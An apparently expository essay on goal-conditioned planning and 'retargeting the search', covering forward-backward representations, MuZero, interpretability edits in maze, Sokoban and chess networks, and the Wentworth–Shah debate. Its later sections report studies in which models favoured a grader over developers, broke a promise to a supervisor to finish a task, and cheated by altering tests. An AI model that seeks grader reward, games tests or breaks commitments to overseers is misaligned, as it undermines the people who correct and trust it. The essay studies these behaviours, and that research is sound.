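Forward-backward representations, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021, try to learn a good policy for every reward before any reward is known. Let $M^\pi(s,a,s')$ be the discounted number of times that an agent visits $s'$ after taking action $a$ in $s$ and then following $\pi$. If the reward depends only on the state, the value of the policy is the sum of $M^\pi(s,a,s')\,r(s')$ over all states. The method gives each policy a label $z$, a list of $d$ numbers, and learns two functions, $F$ and $B$, such that

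$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,z)^{\!\top} B(s')\,\rho(s'), \qquad \pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a F(s,a,z)^{\!\top} z,$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of states in the training data. Given a reward, the agent computes a label:

$$z_r = \sum_{s'} \rho(s')\, r(s')\, B(s').$$

Substituting the approximation into the sum for the value gives $F(s,a,z)^{\!\top} z_r$. The policy with label $z_r$ therefore always chooses the action with the highest value under its own value function, which makes it optimal if the approximation is exact. Changing the reward requires one average over sample states, with no further training or search.

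A product of two lists of $d$ numbers can reproduce $M$ exactly only if $d$ is at least the number of states, because for a fixed policy $M$ has one row and one column per state, and no row is a linear combination of the others. Twelve numbers are enough for the truck task. A task with twenty two-valued variables would need about a million, and practical systems use a few hundred at most. With a small $d$, the approximation can't fully separate rewards for different states. If $B$ is nearly the same for "package at A, truck at A" and "package at A, truck at C", the agent cannot aim for one of them and avoid the other.

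The method has nevertheless worked on complicated bodies. In 2025, Tirinzoni and colleagues combined it with recordings of human movement to control a simulated humanoid. One trained system could imitate a motion, reach a pose or maximise a new reward, and it performed competitively with methods trained for each task. Later the same year, a related system called BFM-Zero did this on a physical humanoid robot.

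Sikchi and colleagues found in 2025 that systems of this kind often contain better policies for a reward than the one whose label they compute. They improved performance by 10% to 40% by trying other labels in the environment for a few tens of episodes. That is little work compared with training from scratch, though the original training had to cover a very wide range of behaviour.

Jin and colleagues worked out in 2020 how much experience such preparation needs. Their agent first explores an environment with $S$ states and $A$ actions without any reward. It then receives a reward function and has to compute a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, without further exploration. Leaving out the factors for the length of an episode, this takes about

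$$\frac{S^2 A}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, and no method can do much better. If the agent knows the reward from the start, about $SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough. Preparing for every reward therefore takes about $S$ times as much experience as preparing for one. To serve any reward, the agent must learn the probability of each possible next state for every action, whereas for one reward it only needs to know how good the next state is on average.

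With a thousand states, exploring once for all rewards takes less experience than exploring again for each one only if there are more than about a thousand rewards. The extra factor arises because actions can have random outcomes. In the truck task, each action has only one possible outcome in a given state, so an agent that has tried each of the 22 state-action pairs once knows enough to plan for any of the twenty goals. A complete model therefore reduces the experience needed for a new goal, but the agent still has to plan for each one.

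### What learned models leave out

A program that plans with a learned model may be able to handle a new goal by keeping the model and running a new search, depending on what the model contains. MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2020, plays chess, Go and Atari games by searching with a model it has learned. Training requires this model to predict the reward, the value of the position and the policy, all of which depend on the current objective. It does not require the model to predict the next position or screen.

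If MuZero learned the truck task with the goal "truck at C", its model could predict the rewards, values and policy it was trained to predict without representing the package. Given the same goal, Fast Downward discards the package before it starts searching. If the goal changed to one involving the package, Fast Downward could recover the package from the PDDL file, while MuZero would need new experience to learn about it.

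He, Moerland and colleagues found in 2023 that, even with the reward unchanged, MuZero's model could not reliably evaluate policies that differed from those in its training data, though it was fairly accurate for behaviour like that of the trained policy. This limits how much MuZero can improve its play by searching more. It also makes the model less reliable under a new goal, which calls for unfamiliar behaviour.

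Training a model to predict what happens next, rather than rewards, does not entirely solve the problem. In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested such world models by changing only the goal. In the standard Push-T task, an agent pushes a block into position, while in the new variant, Avoid-T, it has to move around without touching the block. The physics, possible positions and possible movements are the same in both tasks, but a model trained on Push-T does poorly on Avoid-T.

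The explanation lies in the training data. Recordings of an expert contain only the actions that the expert chose. If $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the expert takes action $a$ in state $s$, a model can fit the recordings by learning

$$T^\pi(s' \mid s) = \int T(s' \mid s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,da,$$

which predicts the next state from the current one and ignores the action. In the truck task, an expert who is delivering the package to A always drives an empty truck from B to C. A model trained on these trips can predict "truck at C" after every such state without using the action. If the goal changes to "truck at A", a planner that asks this model what happens after driving from B to A may get the answer "truck at C".

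Nam and colleagues built eight such variants from four common tasks. They checked statistically that each position and each action in a variant also occurred in the original training data, so only the combinations were unusual. All the families of models they tested had trouble with the new goals. To test whether errors in processing images were the cause, they also trained models on the true state instead of an image, and these models also got worse at prediction and planning under the new goals. A learned model can thus depend on the old goal even if it wasn't given that goal in training, because the goal determined which actions the data contains.

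In *On Sample-Efficient Generalized Planning via Learned Transition Models* (2026), compact networks that learned to predict state transitions performed better on unfamiliar planning tasks than networks that learned to generate action sequences.

In 2025, Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that is good at enough different goals must have learned a model of its environment, and that an observer can recover the model from how the agent responds to goals. To find the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, the observer offers the agent a choice between two goals. Both involve returning to $s$ and trying $a$ a total of $n$ times. The agent achieves the first goal if $s'$ follows at most $r$ times, and the second if $s'$ follows more than $r$ times. The agent's first action commits it to one of them. A competent agent picks the likelier one, so the observer can work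 out the probability from the value of $r$ at which the agent's choice switches.

If the agent's chance of success is always at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible, for goals with up to $n$ steps, the error in a recovered probability $P$ is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a perfect agent and a probability of one half, the error is at most 0.1 for goals with 51 steps and at most 0.01 for goals with 5,001 steps. The theorem assumes that every state is reachable from every other, which excludes tasks with dead ends, such as Sokoban. It also requires goals with several steps, because an agent that only looks one step ahead can be perfect without containing a recoverable model.

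MuZero's narrow model is consistent with this theorem, because MuZero has only one objective per game and the proof relies on a range of goals. The theorem also doesn't establish how an agent stores its model. The agent's responses contain this information, but it could be spread through the same weights that handle the goals.

### Chess with another way to win

Some chess variants come close to a natural experiment, because they keep the ordinary moves and change how a player can win. In King of the Hill, a player can also win by moving the king to one of the four central squares, and in Three-check, by giving check for the third time. A chess engine can keep its move generator and search algorithm for both games. It needs a new test for the end of the game and, for Three-check, a counter for the checks so far. Its evaluation function, which estimates who is winning when the search stops,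 still depends on the old goal.

The new goal test is enough to find wins that lie within the search depth. A king on e1 needs three moves to reach e4, and the opponent replies twice along the way, so a search five half-moves deep will find the win even if its evaluation function comes from ordinary chess. When the win is further away, that evaluation function misleads the search. It favors keeping the king in a corner behind its pawns during the opening, and it values a queen too highly to give one up for a check. In Three-check, a queen is well worth giving up for the third check and often worth giving up for the second.

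Fairy-Stockfish, a version of the Stockfish chess engine that plays many variants, handles this in two ways. Its hand-written evaluation adds terms for the king's distance from its target squares and for the number of checks remaining, and keeps the rest of the formula. The project distributes a separate neural network for each variant, and these networks are not divided into terms in the same way.

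DeepMind researchers also trained AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, from scratch for each of the nine chess variants they explored in 2020. They did so even for a variant that keeps every move the same and only makes stalemate a win instead of a draw. That rule changes the result of many endgames with a king and pawn against a king, but has little effect on most opening positions.

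## Plans and goals found inside trained networks

Training a new network from scratch, as for the chess variants, takes about the most computation of any way to change a goal. Editing the goal inside a trained network would take much less, but researchers first have to find it among the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. They then change the activations they suspect represent the goal and observe what the network does.

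A change in behaviour after such an edit can reflect a change to a single step, a subgoal or the final goal. Suppose a network drives the truck and has learned to deliver the package to A. If an edit makes it turn around once at B, the researchers have steered one step. If there were a second road to C and an edit made the truck take it, they would have changed a subgoal, because the package would still end up at A. They have changed the final goal only if the network now delivers to B from any starting state, about as reliably and with about as few wasted actions as it used to deliver to A. Only this last change would show that the network's skill can be separated from its goal.

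### The maze network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that another team had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner. They could predict which it would do with 82% accuracy from three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71% of the time.

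About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that corresponds to a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected them and found eleven in which high values marked the position of the cheese. When they replaced the activations in these eleven channels with those from another maze, the network's preferred action at the fork changed in 40% of mazes if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% if it was in the same place. They then set just one of the 32,768 activations in the layer to a high value, and the network often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

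They measured how well this worked by taking the geometric mean of the step probabilities along the direct route to a chosen square. In small mazes it averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. At 0.695 per step, the network would stay on a ten-step route only 2.6% of the time, although it could still reach the square by a detour. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must also get the cheese's position through other channels. The edits were less effective for squares far from the route to the top-right corner.

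The edit changes where the network registers cheese, but not its tendency to go to cheese. In a planner's terms, Mini and colleagues edited the part of the state that the goal "reach the cheese" refers to. The pull toward the corner is different because nothing in the picture marks the corner as a goal. Adding a certain pattern of activations strengthened this pull, but subtracting the same pattern did not weaken it. Subtracting a different pattern made the network seek cheese less, but adding it had no effect, so neither pattern could both strengthen and weaken the network's pursuit of a goal.

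### Planned routes in Sokoban

Sokoban is a better test of planning than a maze because a bad push can make a level unsolvable. Several teams have studied a type of network called DRC, which learns the game from rewards alone, without a built-in search algorithm or a model of the rules. It has three layers that run three times before each move, and each layer's channels are grids that match the board.

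In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues used probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict something from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted which way, if any, the agent would next push a box off it. Another predicted from which direction the agent would next step onto it. Both were far more accurate than probes that saw only the board. Together, the predictions for all squares form routes from boxes to targets, often complete early in a level. In one level, the decoded plan first routed a box into a corridor that the box would have blocked, then switched to a longer route that worked. The plans also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving.

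The researchers then edited the agent's plans in levels they had built with a short and a long route. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction to the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates for 200 levels of each type, and for random patterns of similar size.

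| Edited layer | Agent's route | Agent's route, random pattern | Box's route | Box's route, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These edits change a subgoal. The boxes still end up on targets, and the network plans the rest of the long route itself. Bush and colleagues had to repeat part of the edit at every step, and they tested it on specially designed levels. Still, the result is good evidence that the plan is a distinct part of the network's computation, and that researchers can change it while the goal stays the same. Retargeting requires changing the goal and having the network make its own plan for the new one.

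### How the Sokoban network builds a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the plan without probes. They inspected all 96 channels of another DRC network and identified 59 as path channels. A high value at a square in a path channel means that a box or the agent will move from that square in the channel's direction. Eight other channels mostly mark the targets, eight hold the next action, and 21 have no clear meaning.

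From the network's weights, they worked out how it builds a plan:

1. Weights that read the picture activate the path channels next to boxes and targets.
2. Other weights extend these paths square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. They favour going straight over turning.
3. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase its last part, so that a different path can grow.
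4. Where two directions compete on a square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

To test the third step, Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative values positive. In the channels for distant moves, this kept the path from fading in 85% of cases. In one level, the network then planned a route through a wall.

They also edited the channels to change the agent's next action. This worked 99.7% of the time with four of the channels that hold the next action, 86% with the path channels for boxes, and 53% with the path channels for the agent. The best of these scores are higher than any in the table above, but the test is easier because changing a single action counts as a success.

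The network extends paths with the same weights wherever the targets are, so it can handle a new arrangement of targets without retraining. Like DeepCubeA<sub>g</sub>, it receives its goal as an input. The researchers could also change the search without changing the goal. The original network failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 × 15 because the activations faded along long paths. When the researchers multiplied the weights that update the layers' memory by 1.2, the network solved zigzag levels up to 25 × 25. With a factor of 1.4, the plan got stuck in a loop on a 40 × 40 level.

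The target squares are only partly separate from the plan. Eight channels mark them, but the picture also feeds directly into the path channels, both where paths begin and where they stop. Overwriting the eight channels would therefore leave much of the real targets' influence in place. An experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues fits this account. They erased what various channels had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute those channels from the current picture. Erasing the path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 58%, while erasing all 37 others, including the target channels, reduced it by 10.5%. The network can recompute the targets from the picture at every step, but it relies on stored information for its plan.

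The network has no separate component for evaluating paths, because the values in the path channels both record a path and determine which path the network chooses. Training penalised every step, so the network should prefer short paths, and it usually takes them, but no activation represents a path's length. A short path normally wins because it connects first. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this by starting the network with two unfinished paths, one 13 squares long and one 7, each with two squares missing. The network chose the longer one. When the long path was missing three squares and the short one two, it chose the short one. Changing the network's preference for short paths would therefore mean changing how paths grow, whereas a programmer can change the cost of an action in A\* without changing the search.

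Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. It does seem to contain a search, and they found similar channels and weights in four networks they trained separately. But a red square is a target because the weights start paths there. A user can have the boxes pushed to four other squares by colouring those squares red in the picture. A goal such as "keep the boxes apart" can't be set by colouring squares. The edits in both Sokoban studies changed routes and actions, so we can't tell from them whether the search could serve such a goal.

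### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a search program, but the network also plays well alone. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether the network itself considers future moves. The network has 109 million parameters in 15 layers, with a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. They used 22,500 puzzles that this network solves but a smaller version does not. Each solution includes at least the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move.

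They took one square at a time and replaced its activations with those from a slightly altered position. In layer 10, doing this to the square where the player's second move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower its probability from 50% to 13%. Among the remaining squares, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, the largest reduction was only 0.55. A probe could also predict the player's second move with 92% accuracy before the first had been made. Much of the information about the second move reaches the first move through a single attention head, a component that passes information between squares.

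Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of moves up to the seventh (the player's fourth), where they were faint. In positions with two roughly equal first moves, disrupting the continuation of one often made the other more likely, which suggests that the network compares lines of play. Cruz could not determine whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

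Look-ahead does not always decide the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) decoded the move that each layer would play and collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. The network showed signs of look-ahead on these puzzles too. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, but the network usually played a quiet move. When the researchers shifted the activations in a late layer to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same edit gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

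That edit changed how the network weighs caution against attack, but the aim was still to win. It also reveals a difficulty in giving a network's search a new goal. Even if the look-ahead found good moves for the new goal, later layers could still override them with habits learned under the old one. Sandmann and colleagues found that the training procedure would have favoured the correct move in 99.4% of the puzzles, so these habits can persist even where they conflict with the goal the network was trained for.

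The chess experiments do not show where, or whether, the network stores the goal of checkmate, because the goal was always the same. A good test would be King of the Hill, a variant in which a player can also win by moving the king to the centre. If the look-ahead were separable from its goal, a small edit to the network might make it find routes for the king to the centre. Cruz suggests chess with slightly different rules as a topic for future work.

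### Goals in language models

A user can easily replace a language model's goal by typing a new instruction, but what happens inside the model is less clear. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes tests of GPT-OSS-20B in a grid world, where the model had to move to a goal square. Probes could decode the positions of the agent and the goal from the model's activations. Before the model wrote out its reasoning, they could also decode plans several steps long. Afterwards, the activations mostly held information about the next action, so editing them at that point might change one step without changing the plan. The model coped well with irrelevant changes to the grid, but objects that merely looked like goals biased its behaviour.

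These probes locate a goal but don't test what happens when someone changes it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment that comes closer to such a test. Anthropic found that its model Claude Fable 5 had an internal representation of the grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers during training. Steering the activations against this representation changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. But the edit weakened one influence on the model without putting a new goal in its place. The lower reward is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the model lost skill or that it exploited the scoring less.

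### Changing a belief about what someone wants

Højmark and colleagues' own experiments tested whether a model does what its users and developers want or what it expects the grader to reward. During ordinary training these usually coincide, so behaviour alone cannot distinguish them. The researchers separated them as follows:

1. Generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, according to which the grader prefers one behaviour and the developer's leadership prefers the opposite.
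2. Generate a second set with the two preferences swapped.
3. Train one copy of the model on each set. The documents describe only what each party wants, never what models do.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often they show the behaviour.

If $R_1$ is the rate of the behaviour when the grader is supposed to want it, and $R_2$ is the rate when the leadership is, the measure is

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

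A positive value means the model sides with the grader. Most tests used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Some versions replaced the leadership with users or a fictional EU law.

The researchers applied this to four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later stages sided with the grader more than earlier ones. In conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as users against leadership, the results changed much less across stages. This makes it unlikely that later stages had simply learned the documents better.

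In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Grader wants the task finished, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task finished | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

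The documents probably did more than change one belief. Both sets made the early model break its promise much less often than before, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general. This makes the individual percentages harder to interpret, but it affects the comparison between stages less because both stages received the same documents. However, the evidence for a trend comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks.

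The documents that moved the late model from 9% to 87% changed its belief about what someone wants, not its goal. Similarly, a driver whose goal is to take a package wherever the customer wants it will go to B after hearing that the customer wants it there, and the driver's goal stays the same. Højmark and colleagues can infer that the late model tends to follow the grader because that tendency persists when its information about the grader changes. They did not find or edit a stored goal in the model. The cheese experiment has the same structure, except that the information that changes is about a location instead of a preference.

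Further training did change the model's tendency to follow the grader. Højmark and colleagues also produced such changes deliberately by training three copies of the model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each copy sided with the party it had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, however, the copy trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader, as the original model did. The researchers suspect that this small amount of training produced surface patterns more than deep preferences. The tests measured whose wishes each copy followed, not whether it had kept its skill.

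The effect of training can vary a lot between models. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on programming tasks in a way that led both to cheat by altering the tests. Højmark and colleagues measured how much each model's choice between two ways of building lists shifted with the grader's supposed preference. Training had increased the average shift from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

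## Giving a trained system's search a new goal

If a trained network contains a search that accepts many goals, researchers might be able to change what the network pursues by replacing one input to that search. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposed aligning AI systems in this way and called the strategy "Just Retarget the Search". It requires much better interpretability tools, meaning methods for working out what a network's weights and activations represent. With such tools, researchers would:

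1. Find the system's own concept of whatever they want it to pursue, such as what its user intends.
2. Find the internal search process.
3. Set the goal of that search to the concept from step 1.

Alignment researchers distinguish outer alignment, which is choosing a good goal, from inner alignment, which is getting a trained system to pursue that goal. Wentworth argued that retargeting would eliminate the inner problem but not the outer one. The proposal depends on two assumptions, that the system has a usable concept of the target and that it has developed a general-purpose search, which accepts a wide range of problems. Wentworth acknowledged that either assumption could be false, but suggested that a system without a general search might not be very dangerous.

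### Why training might produce a general search

Wentworth defended the second assumption in a follow-up post, starting from the claim that training favours compact solutions. Suppose a network has $n$ parameters with two possible values each, and a solution fixes $k$ of them. Then $2^{n-k}$ settings of the network implement that solution. A solution that fixes ten fewer parameters has 1,024 times as many settings, so training is more likely to find it. A system that faces many problems could store a separate trick for each, but one general method uses fewer parameters.

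This argument covers the number of parameters but not running time. A general search is a short program that can take a long time to run, and a network has a limited number of layers to run it in. The Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied updates its three layers only three times per move. Under such a limit, training may use spare parameters to store guidance for the goals that come up most often, much as Korf used 82 megabytes of tables to shorten the search for Rubik's Cube solutions. *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* argues for a similar claim about explicit goals, but accepts that simple heuristics often do just as well and run much faster. Its argument applies only to systems whose training environments are very complex and diverse.

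Wentworth also argued that search is recursive. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, a program can first look for routes to Sacramento or San Francisco. These are smaller problems of the same kind, so the program can call itself to solve them. To do that, it has to accept goals other than the final one. Planners work like this too. GPS sets up subgoals, and FF treats the preconditions of selected actions as new goals.

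But a recursive search only has to accept the goals that come up as subproblems. On a road map, any city can be an intermediate stop, so practice on long trips covers nearly every destination. In the truck task, delivering the package to A can require getting the truck to A, B or C and getting the package into the truck, but it never requires bringing the package to B or C. A search that learned only from deliveries to A would have practised reaching five of the task's seven facts, and "package at B" would not be one of them.

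The last premise is that heuristics depend on the environment much more than on the goal. For example, someone with little free time can plan a meeting, a holiday or a trip to the cinema by finding a free slot first. This rule depends on how much free time they have, but hardly on what the slot is for. Wentworth expects this pattern to be common because the same few constraints, such as time, money and the laws of physics, limit most plans. Storing solutions to recurring subproblems would also help with many goals.

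Planners do compute some information of this kind, such as HSPr's list of facts that can never be true at the same time. The free-slot rule is similar because it determines what to consider first without estimating how close a plan is to its goal. Estimates of the remaining distance to the goal are different. FF's helpful actions for the two deliveries overlap at first, but not once the truck is back at B with the package. The premise fits the early part of a plan best, when different goals need the same preparations.

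### Shah's objection

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that retargeting an A\* search means changing both the goal and the heuristic. Even if researchers knew exactly which goal they wanted, it would be unclear how to change the heuristic, because A\* heuristics are very specific to their setting and goal. Shah expected more powerful systems to need even more specialised heuristics.

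Wentworth replied that relaxation generates heuristics automatically. If a program ignores the walls of a maze, the shortest path is a straight line, and the length of that line can guide a search through the real maze. The same method works for any pair of points in the maze.

The evidence from planners supports Wentworth about the generator and Shah about its output. The code for the additive heuristic works for any planning task, so nobody has to work out how to adapt it to a new goal. But most of the estimates that such code produces are for one goal. Straight-line distance is a special case because it is a function of two points:

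$$h(s,t) = \sqrt{(x_s - x_t)^2 + (y_s - y_t)^2}.$$

A relaxation yields a formula like this only if someone can solve the relaxed problem for every goal at once, as they can for a maze without walls. Nobody has such a formula for the delete relaxation, so a planner must solve the relaxed task again for each goal. Wentworth's reply therefore works if the trained system contains the generator, but not if it contains only the results. DeepCubeA contains only results, because it learned only distances to the solved cube.

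Shah then distinguished two designs. A system might call a search as a subroutine, with other parts choosing its subgoals and heuristics, or the whole system might be a single search with one fixed goal. Shah saw no reason for training to keep a single-goal search general, since heuristics that only work for its one goal would make it faster. Wentworth had in mind a design closer to the first, and wanted to change only the "outermost call", so that the system could still set its own subgoals. Shah accepted that a trained system could have this design and saw no very strong reason for retargeting to fail in it, but still expected real systems to be more closely tuned to their training, with search playing a smaller part.

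Changing only the outermost call leaves alone any searches the system uses to answer questions of fact, such as where the package is. If an edit made those searches look for the answer people would like best, the system would act on false information. In an ordinary program, the outermost goal may be a single value in memory. The Sokoban network has no such value, because information about its targets enters the path channels directly as well as through the channels that mark the targets.

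Shah also argued that which plans a system considers may matter more than how it selects among them. Suppose a system drafts some plans for its old goal and then picks the one that best serves a new goal. If the drafts' value for the new goal follows a normal distribution, the best of ten is on average 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical draft, and the best of a million is 4.9 better. This is a large gain if the drafts differ a lot in how well they serve the new goal. But if the new goal is to have the package at B and every draft delivers it to A, the standard deviation is zero, and a million drafts are no better than one.

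They disagreed about people as well. Shah doubted that anyone could easily retarget an adult's search, even with the ability to read and edit the brain. Wentworth thought it would basically work, because people regularly take on jobs they have never done before. He expected the retargeted person to pursue their one goal far more single-mindedly than a normal person does. But taking a new job is weak evidence that retargeting would work, because the employee may have changed only a subgoal and still be working for the same salary or approval.

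### A heuristic for the wrong delivery

The truck task shows what can happen when an edit changes the goal but not the guidance. Greedy search with exact distances to "package at A" but a goal test for "package at B" expands nine states before it selects a goal state, compared with five under the right distances. It expands them in this order:

| Step | Truck | Package | Old estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
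| 1 | A | C | 6 |
| 2 | B | C | 5 |
| 3 | C | C | 4 |
| 4 | C | in truck | 3 |
| 5 | B | in truck | 2 |
| 6 | A | in truck | 1 |
| 7 | A | A | 0 |
| 8 | B | A | 0 |
| 9 | C | A | 0 |
| Goal | B | B | 3 |

The search generates the goal state at step 5, when it evaluates unloading at B. The old estimate is 3 for that state and 1 for driving on to A, so the search explores driving on to A first. It expands all three states in which the old goal holds before it returns to the goal state.

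Four extra expansions do little harm, but the number can grow quickly with the size of the task. Suppose the goal changes from "package 1 at A" to "package 1 at B" in the version with ten packages at C and a truck that can carry them all. The old estimate is 0 for all 3 × 4<sup>9</sup> = 786,432 states with package 1 at A, wherever the other nine are. The search expands all of these, and then every state with an estimate of 1 or 2, before it selects a goal state.

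| Guidance after the change | States expanded, one package | States expanded, ten packages |
|---|---|---|
| Exact distances to the old goal | 9 | 1,310,724 |
| None (A\* with $h = 0$) | 5 | 68 |
| Additive heuristic, computed for the new goal | 5 | 5 |
| Exact distances to the new goal | 5 | 5 |

A search that tests each state as soon as it is generated would detect the delivery at B and stop after five expansions, but only because the old route passes the new destination. For the goal "packages 1 and 2 at B", such a search would still expand more than a million states using the old distances, although seven are enough with the correct distances.

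The additive heuristic does as well as exact distances here, so retargeting works perfectly if the system can compute new guidance. If it can't, the search is slow but eventually reaches the right goal, because the goal test is correct. Editing only the goal test would not change the behaviour of a system that follows its guidance without searching. It would still drive to A and unload the package there.

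### Specialised systems and slower ones

Another critic of the proposal argued that the best system for one objective, given a fixed amount of computation, can hardly be retargetable. The critic's example was Stockfish with a new objective, to maximise the largest number of pawns it ever has. Taken literally, this objective is trivial, because a player starts with eight pawns and can never gain one, but the objection does apply to a goal such as finishing the game with as many pawns as possible. Stockfish's evaluation function scores a pawn by how much it helps to win. Endgame tables, which programs compute backward from finished games, record who wins but not how many pawns are left. As with the chess variants, the engine could keep its move generator and search but would need a new evaluation function and new tables.

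The critic also expected specialised heuristics to multiply a system's speed so much that a general system could not compete, and compared random sorting with quicksort. Goal-specific tables can have large effects, as when Culberson and Schaeffer's databases reduced the number of nodes searched by a factor of more than a thousand. But quicksort better supports the view that a fast method can serve many goals. It sorts ten items with about 24 comparisons on average, while random shuffling needs about 3.6 million attempts, and it is just as fast if a user replaces "smaller number first" with "earlier surname first", because it relies on a structure that all orderings share. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much of a capable system's skill carries over to new goals, as quicksort does, and how much is tied to one goal, like an endgame table.

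Defenders of the proposal replied that highly specialised systems are not the most worrying, because a system has to generalise well to be dangerous in many settings. The critic answered that even general systems are much better at pursuing some goals than others. People, for instance, are better at seeking status than at making large cubes of iron.

A retargeted system might not need to be fast, however. If researchers can edit one system, they can probably edit all the most capable ones, which could then pursue the right goal well enough, even if inefficiently. The critic thought that even moderate competition from unedited systems would undermine this plan, and expected an efficiency gap much larger than a factor of ten. In the ten-package example, a search with the old guidance is about 260,000 times slower than one with the right guidance. A search with no heuristic is only about 14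 times slower, so discarding the old guidance can be much better than keeping it.

The edited system could also learn new guidance, as planners that start without a heuristic do. But further training might change its goal again. Wentworth expected that researchers would need to retarget a system regularly during training, before a wrong goal becomes established.

If editing the goal is too hard, researchers could still use their tools to read it. They would stop training once the search has a stable goal, check that goal, and, if it is wrong, start again with a different training set-up. This does not require the search to work with a new goal, but each attempt may take a large part of a full training run.

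How well retargeting works depends mostly on where a system's guidance comes from. The table applies this to goals that leave some facts open, because relabelling the cube's pieces is already enough to retarget a system to a fully specified arrangement.

| Source of guidance | Example | Effect of changing only the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Computed at run time | FF, additive heuristic | The planner computes estimates for the new goal at its usual speed |
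| Stored for one goal | Korf's tables, DeepCubeA | The old estimates mislead the search until someone rebuilds the tables (about an hour in 1997) or retrains the network (36 hours) |
| Learned for many goals | DeepCubeA<sub>g</sub> | The network works at once for goals like those in training, and solved 99.4% of random cube goals |

Language models probably come closest to the last row, because their training covers a huge variety of tasks and a user can set a new one by typing it. But Wentworth wanted to change the goal the system is pursuing when it follows instructions, and that goal depends on what its training favoured.

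### What varied training favours

Wentworth's argument relies on varied training to produce a general search. Several recent works examine what else such training produces. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to study when reinforcement learning favours reward-seeking, meaning reasoning about how to get reward, over habits that earn reward without it. In the model, more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to prevail over such habits. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more diversity it needs, and this relationship is approximately a power law.

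Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) replaces qualitative arguments of this kind with measurable quantities. Its method, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Van der Weij and colleagues tested the method on several training pipelines and models. They predict that more varied training, with the same total computation, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

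A simple calculation shows why. If a training run's 10,000 updates are split evenly, each environment gets 1,000 updates when there are ten environments and ten when there are a thousand. With a thousand environments, a habit that is useful in one of them has ten updates in which to develop, while a strategy that works in all of them can benefit from all 10,000. This holds only if learning in one environment carries over to the others, as a reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out. Another reader noted that arithmetic also carries over well, though it has nothing to do with seeking reward.

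The two kinds of generality affect retargeting differently. Arithmetic, or the ability to work out a heuristic for an unfamiliar problem, would remain useful after a change of goal, which helps the proposal. But reward-seeking is itself a goal, so varied training may produce a general search and also give it an outermost goal that its developers did not want. Shah similarly asked why, if a system could work well with one fixed target, training wouldn't already have fixed that target as "reward". Højmark and colleagues give a reason to expect something like this, because keeping track of what the grader scores highly earns a high reward under almost any reward function.

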